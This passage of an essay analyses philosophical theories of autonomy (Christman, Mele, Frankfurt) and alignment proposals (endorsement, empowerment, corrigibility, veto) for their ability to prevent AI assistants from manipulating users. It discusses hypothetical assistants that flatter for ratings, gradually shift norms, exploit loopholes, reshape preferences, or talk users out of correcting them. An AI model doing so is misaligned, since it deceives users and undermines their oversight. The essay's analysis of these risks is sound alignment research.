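Dworkin gave no general test for which influences violate procedural independence. John Christman tried to give one in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that formed it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to that process. Her judgement must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can have interfered with her ability to reflect. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history.

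The man with the letter resented the news, but he would hardly object to having learned it from an accurate account of his own scan. He might well object to the flattery if he learned that the assistant praises nearly everyone because praise gets good ratings. Christman's test separates the two cases if the man knows why he was praised. But a man who believes the praise is a fair assessment, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have done, has no reason to resist it.

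Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes the best-known case of engineered values. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is just as gifted but cares about other things too, and her dean wants more work from her. He hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of it on reflection. Their present attitudes are the same, but Mele holds that Ann is autonomous about her work and Beth isn't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life.

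Mele's condition clearly applies to an assistant that could rewrite someone's values while she slept, but conversation seldom changes values that way. The man hears the compliments, thinks about them and agrees with them, so the flattery uses his capacities at least as much as it bypasses them, and the condition doesn't settle his case.

Whoever manipulates a person can also manipulate the judgement that these tests rely on. The brainwashers could also have made Beth grateful for being brainwashed, so that she would thank the dean when she learned what he did. Christman can dismiss her gratitude by arguing that something interfered with her reflection, but only if he has already classified the brainwashing as interference. A year of friendly conversations with an assistant is much harder to classify than brainwashing.

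Byrnes suggests in a footnote that people should judge an influence before it happens, since a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about it afterwards. The developer could ask a user in advance which kinds of influence he is willing to let change his mind. A commenter went further and argued that influence a person has consented to becomes guidance, as in therapy or life coaching. Another replied that a fair number of people consent to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. People who consent to coaching are predicting, from what they know of the coach, that they will find the changes beneficial. They aren't approving in advance of whatever the coach might do. And once someone has used an assistant for years, its past influence may already affect his answer about which future influence he would accept.

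*Disputing Autonomy* raises a broader complaint against Christman and Mele as well as Frankfurt. It argues that their theories treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter, and so have trouble explaining how people claim it, dispute it and settle those disputes with one another. An assistant's users are unusually well placed to have such a dispute because there is a written record, whereas few people could reconstruct how a friend changed their mind over a year. The man's wife or doctor could read the conversation about the letter, and the assistant has had no chance to influence their view of it.

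### Letting people judge each case

An AI could also learn from many people's judgments which conversations they regard as counsel and which as manipulation, and then keep to counsel, rather than follow a rule. Most people who read the two conversations would approve of the explanation and dislike the flattery. Their judgments would be better evidence than the man's own, since he enjoyed the flattery.

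Byrnes worries that an AI with its own goals could shift the standards people judge by. He imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to respect social norms. It might lead society to accept a life of drug-induced pleasure so gradually that each step was acceptable by the norms of the time. He isn't sure how serious the danger is, and he limits the argument to brain-like AI, declining to comment on language models.

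One commenter thought that human judgement would be good enough. A user could tell an obedient AI not to manipulate her by her own standards and to report any doubtful cases. If the AI liked pink ponies, it would have to admit that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies attractive, and she could tell it to stop. Another replied that such an AI would look for whatever influence produced the most ponies without seeming manipulative to her at the time, even if an outsider might call the result severe manipulation. The first commenter answered that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for loopholes in it. They disagree more about what training will produce than about what manipulation is.

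### Whether manipulation has a precise definition

Byrnes suspects that all these proposals struggle for the same reason. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People intuitively picture a person's will as a source of action with no causes behind it.
2. On this picture, someone is empowered when her will can accomplish what it wants.
3. She is manipulated when her action traces back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the pressing to Bob.
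4. In reality, every will has causes. An empty stomach releases a hormone that makes a person want food, and someone who notices this may feel a little like a puppet.
5. So the picture doesn't correspond to anything in the world, and an AI that understood people well would find less and less use for it.

He adds that people often call an influence counsel if they like the result and manipulation if they don't. People skilled at changing what others want mostly use the skill, and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI that wished not to manipulate anyone might do the same. He currently guesses that empowerment, manipulation and several related concepts have no precise definition, or at least none that would help make AI safe.

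Several commenters thought this too pessimistic. One defined a central case without mentioning free will. In this case, one party tells another falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the first party's preferences. Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will partly to persuade readers that a definition might not exist, and that he had made most of his case by reviewing the proposals one by one. The commenter's definition covers Bob and his button, but it covers the flattery only if the compliments gave the man a false belief and his drinking served the assistant's preferences.

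Another commenter classified persuasion as counsel if it is good for the person persuaded, and as manipulation if it is bad for that person and good for the persuader. This test would classify a flatterer that profits from the man's drinking as manipulative. But it requires an account of what is good for him that doesn't come from his endorsements, and the assistant was supposed to learn what serves him from those endorsements.

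In a more theoretical reply, one commenter suggested that a natural definition of manipulation may exist even though nobody has found it. He argued that a general intelligence probably solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones for its different parts to work on. If those parts rewrote one another's goals, the whole system would fail, so any successful general intelligence must contain some form of non-manipulation. Byrnes illustrated the idea with someone who wants to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes so that he can look nice that evening. He doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because he keeps the evening in mind while he works on the drying. Byrnes thinks the mind works more like an eye moving over a painting than like a set of separate agents. The commenter replied that people often lose sight of the larger goal, and admitted that his argument doesn't show what the definition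 would be.

Jacob Cannell also replied to Byrnes, who had criticised *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* for brushing aside the fact that an AI can manipulate human desires. Cannell said the passage in question concerned technical details in the definition of empowerment. He agreed that the problem complicates every approach to alignment, and accepted that an AI trying to empower people might find that manipulating them was the best way to do it. Parents face a similar trade-off with their children. He therefore defended empowerment as no worse than other approaches, without claiming that it protects people from manipulation.

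Frankfurt's theory partly avoids Byrnes's argument because it doesn't depend on what caused a person's desires, but for the same reason it can't exclude implanted ones. Dworkin, Christman and Mele have to distinguish acceptable causes from unacceptable ones without assuming that some causes are themselves uncaused. Byrnes seems right that nobody has a precise way to do this. A vague distinction can still be useful, but it gives less protection against a system that gains by exploiting its vagueness.

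### Endorsement as a veto

Designers could let a user's disapproval stop the assistant instead of scoring the assistant on how much the user approves. In the case of the woman who wanted to read novels, an assistant scored on approval gains by raising her rating of her evenings from 5 to 9. If the rating matters only when it is low enough for her to refuse, the assistant gains nothing from that increase. She would have rated her first evenings of videos at 2, and she could have stopped the plan then.

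Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose AI whose only overriding goal is to keep a designated person, the principal, able to guide and correct it. Its actions should be easy to reverse and abort, and it should ask for advice before irreversible decisions. In one example, the AI finds a refrigerator door open. It closes the door and tells the principal, because she can warm the food later if closing it was a mistake, whereas leaving it open might spoil the food for good. The paper is a research plan that proposes testing, among other things, whether this approach prevents gradual manipulation of the principal.

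A veto can give an assistant whose goal is to finish its tasks an incentive to talk people out of objecting. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way of modifying an AI's goals that might reduce this incentive. The AI pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent corrections without losing any reward by doing so. An actual correction doesn't change that target, so the AI gains nothing by resisting it. The researchers prove that such goals encourage an AI to let people override it mid-action, and they found corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that received the goals as prompts. The method also requires the AI to consider only near-term reward, which removes the incentive to influence people gradually but not the incentive to influence them in ways that work immediately.

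The two conversations show where a veto helps and where it doesn't. The man can't unlearn what the scan found, so a cautious assistant would ask whether he wanted to know before explaining it, and he could refuse. That seems right. But he would never veto the compliments. A veto protects people only from what they dislike at the time, so it doesn't help someone whose standards have already changed.

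It also gives up much of what made endorsement attractive. The criterion was supposed to identify which of a person's desires an assistant should help with, but a veto only determines when the assistant should stop, so the assistant has to get its aims from her instructions or from somewhere else. Keeping every choice reversible would defeat the purpose of a request like Ulysses's and would rule out help with many of the commitments people value most. Changes in taste may not be reversible. The woman can delete the video app in a minute, but that won't bring back the love of novels she had a year ago.

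### Options weighted by what she seems to want

Heitzig and Potham suggest another compromise at the end of their paper. Instead of counting every possible goal alike, an AI could start out ignorant and gradually form beliefs about what the person wants. The plain sum over goals would become an average weighted by those beliefs:

I = log₂ (w₁C₁^ζ + w₂C₂^ζ + … + wₙCₙ^ζ)

Here w is the current estimate of how likely she is to have each goal, and the weights add up to 1. Designers could choose any point between a pure empowerer and a pure assistant by changing how fast the AI learns and unlearns.

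Weights learned only from behaviour would still favour an unwanted habit, so a designer might have the AI learn from endorsements, though Heitzig and Potham don't propose this. For the woman who drifts into a bet one evening in ten, with ζ = 2, the bet and her four other activities each start with a weight of 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 = 0.848 with the app open and 0.8 with it blocked, so blocking counts as a loss. Blocking becomes a gain once the weight on betting falls below about 0.16 and the other four activities share the difference.

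Suppose she tells the assistant every week that she would rather not want to bet, and each time the weight on betting moves 5% closer to zero. The assistant favours the block after five weeks, or after 23 weeks if the weight moves 1% each time.

Because the estimate updates slowly, one midnight plea or one week of flattery barely changes it. But if an assistant changed what the woman endorsed and she kept her new view for a year, the estimate would move 93% of the way to that view at the faster rate and 41% at the slower one. Slow updating also holds her to her old goals for just as long when she has changed her mind for good reasons of her own.

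Any weighting brings back an incentive to change people's preferences, which the plain sum doesn't create. Suppose the assistant can reliably give the other woman an enjoyable evening of videos, with C = 1, but succeeds with novels only 60% of the time. If it thinks she is equally likely to want either, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 1 = 0.68. If it talks her into preferring videos and its estimate moves to 0.1 for novels and 0.9 for videos, the sum rises to about 0.94. The plain sum is 1.36 whatever she prefers, so the assistant gains nothing by persuading her. Designers could remove the incentive by having the assistant judge future evenings with today's estimate, but that would fix her standards at today's, with the drawbacks that Carroll and colleagues found in their 2024 comparison of objectives.

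Heitzig and Potham also mention using their measure as a limit instead of a goal. An assistant could pursue what its user endorses on condition that her long-term power, measured by counting her options, never falls below its starting level. This limit could rule out the flattery that the man would never have objected to, because a failing liver closes off most of what he might later want to do, whatever he thinks of his drinking. Heitzig and Potham warn that the limit may be impossible to meet, since illness and age reduce people's options however well an assistant behaves. It would also stop the assistant from helping a novice take a vow of obedience, even if she had thought about it for ten years and nobody had influenced her.
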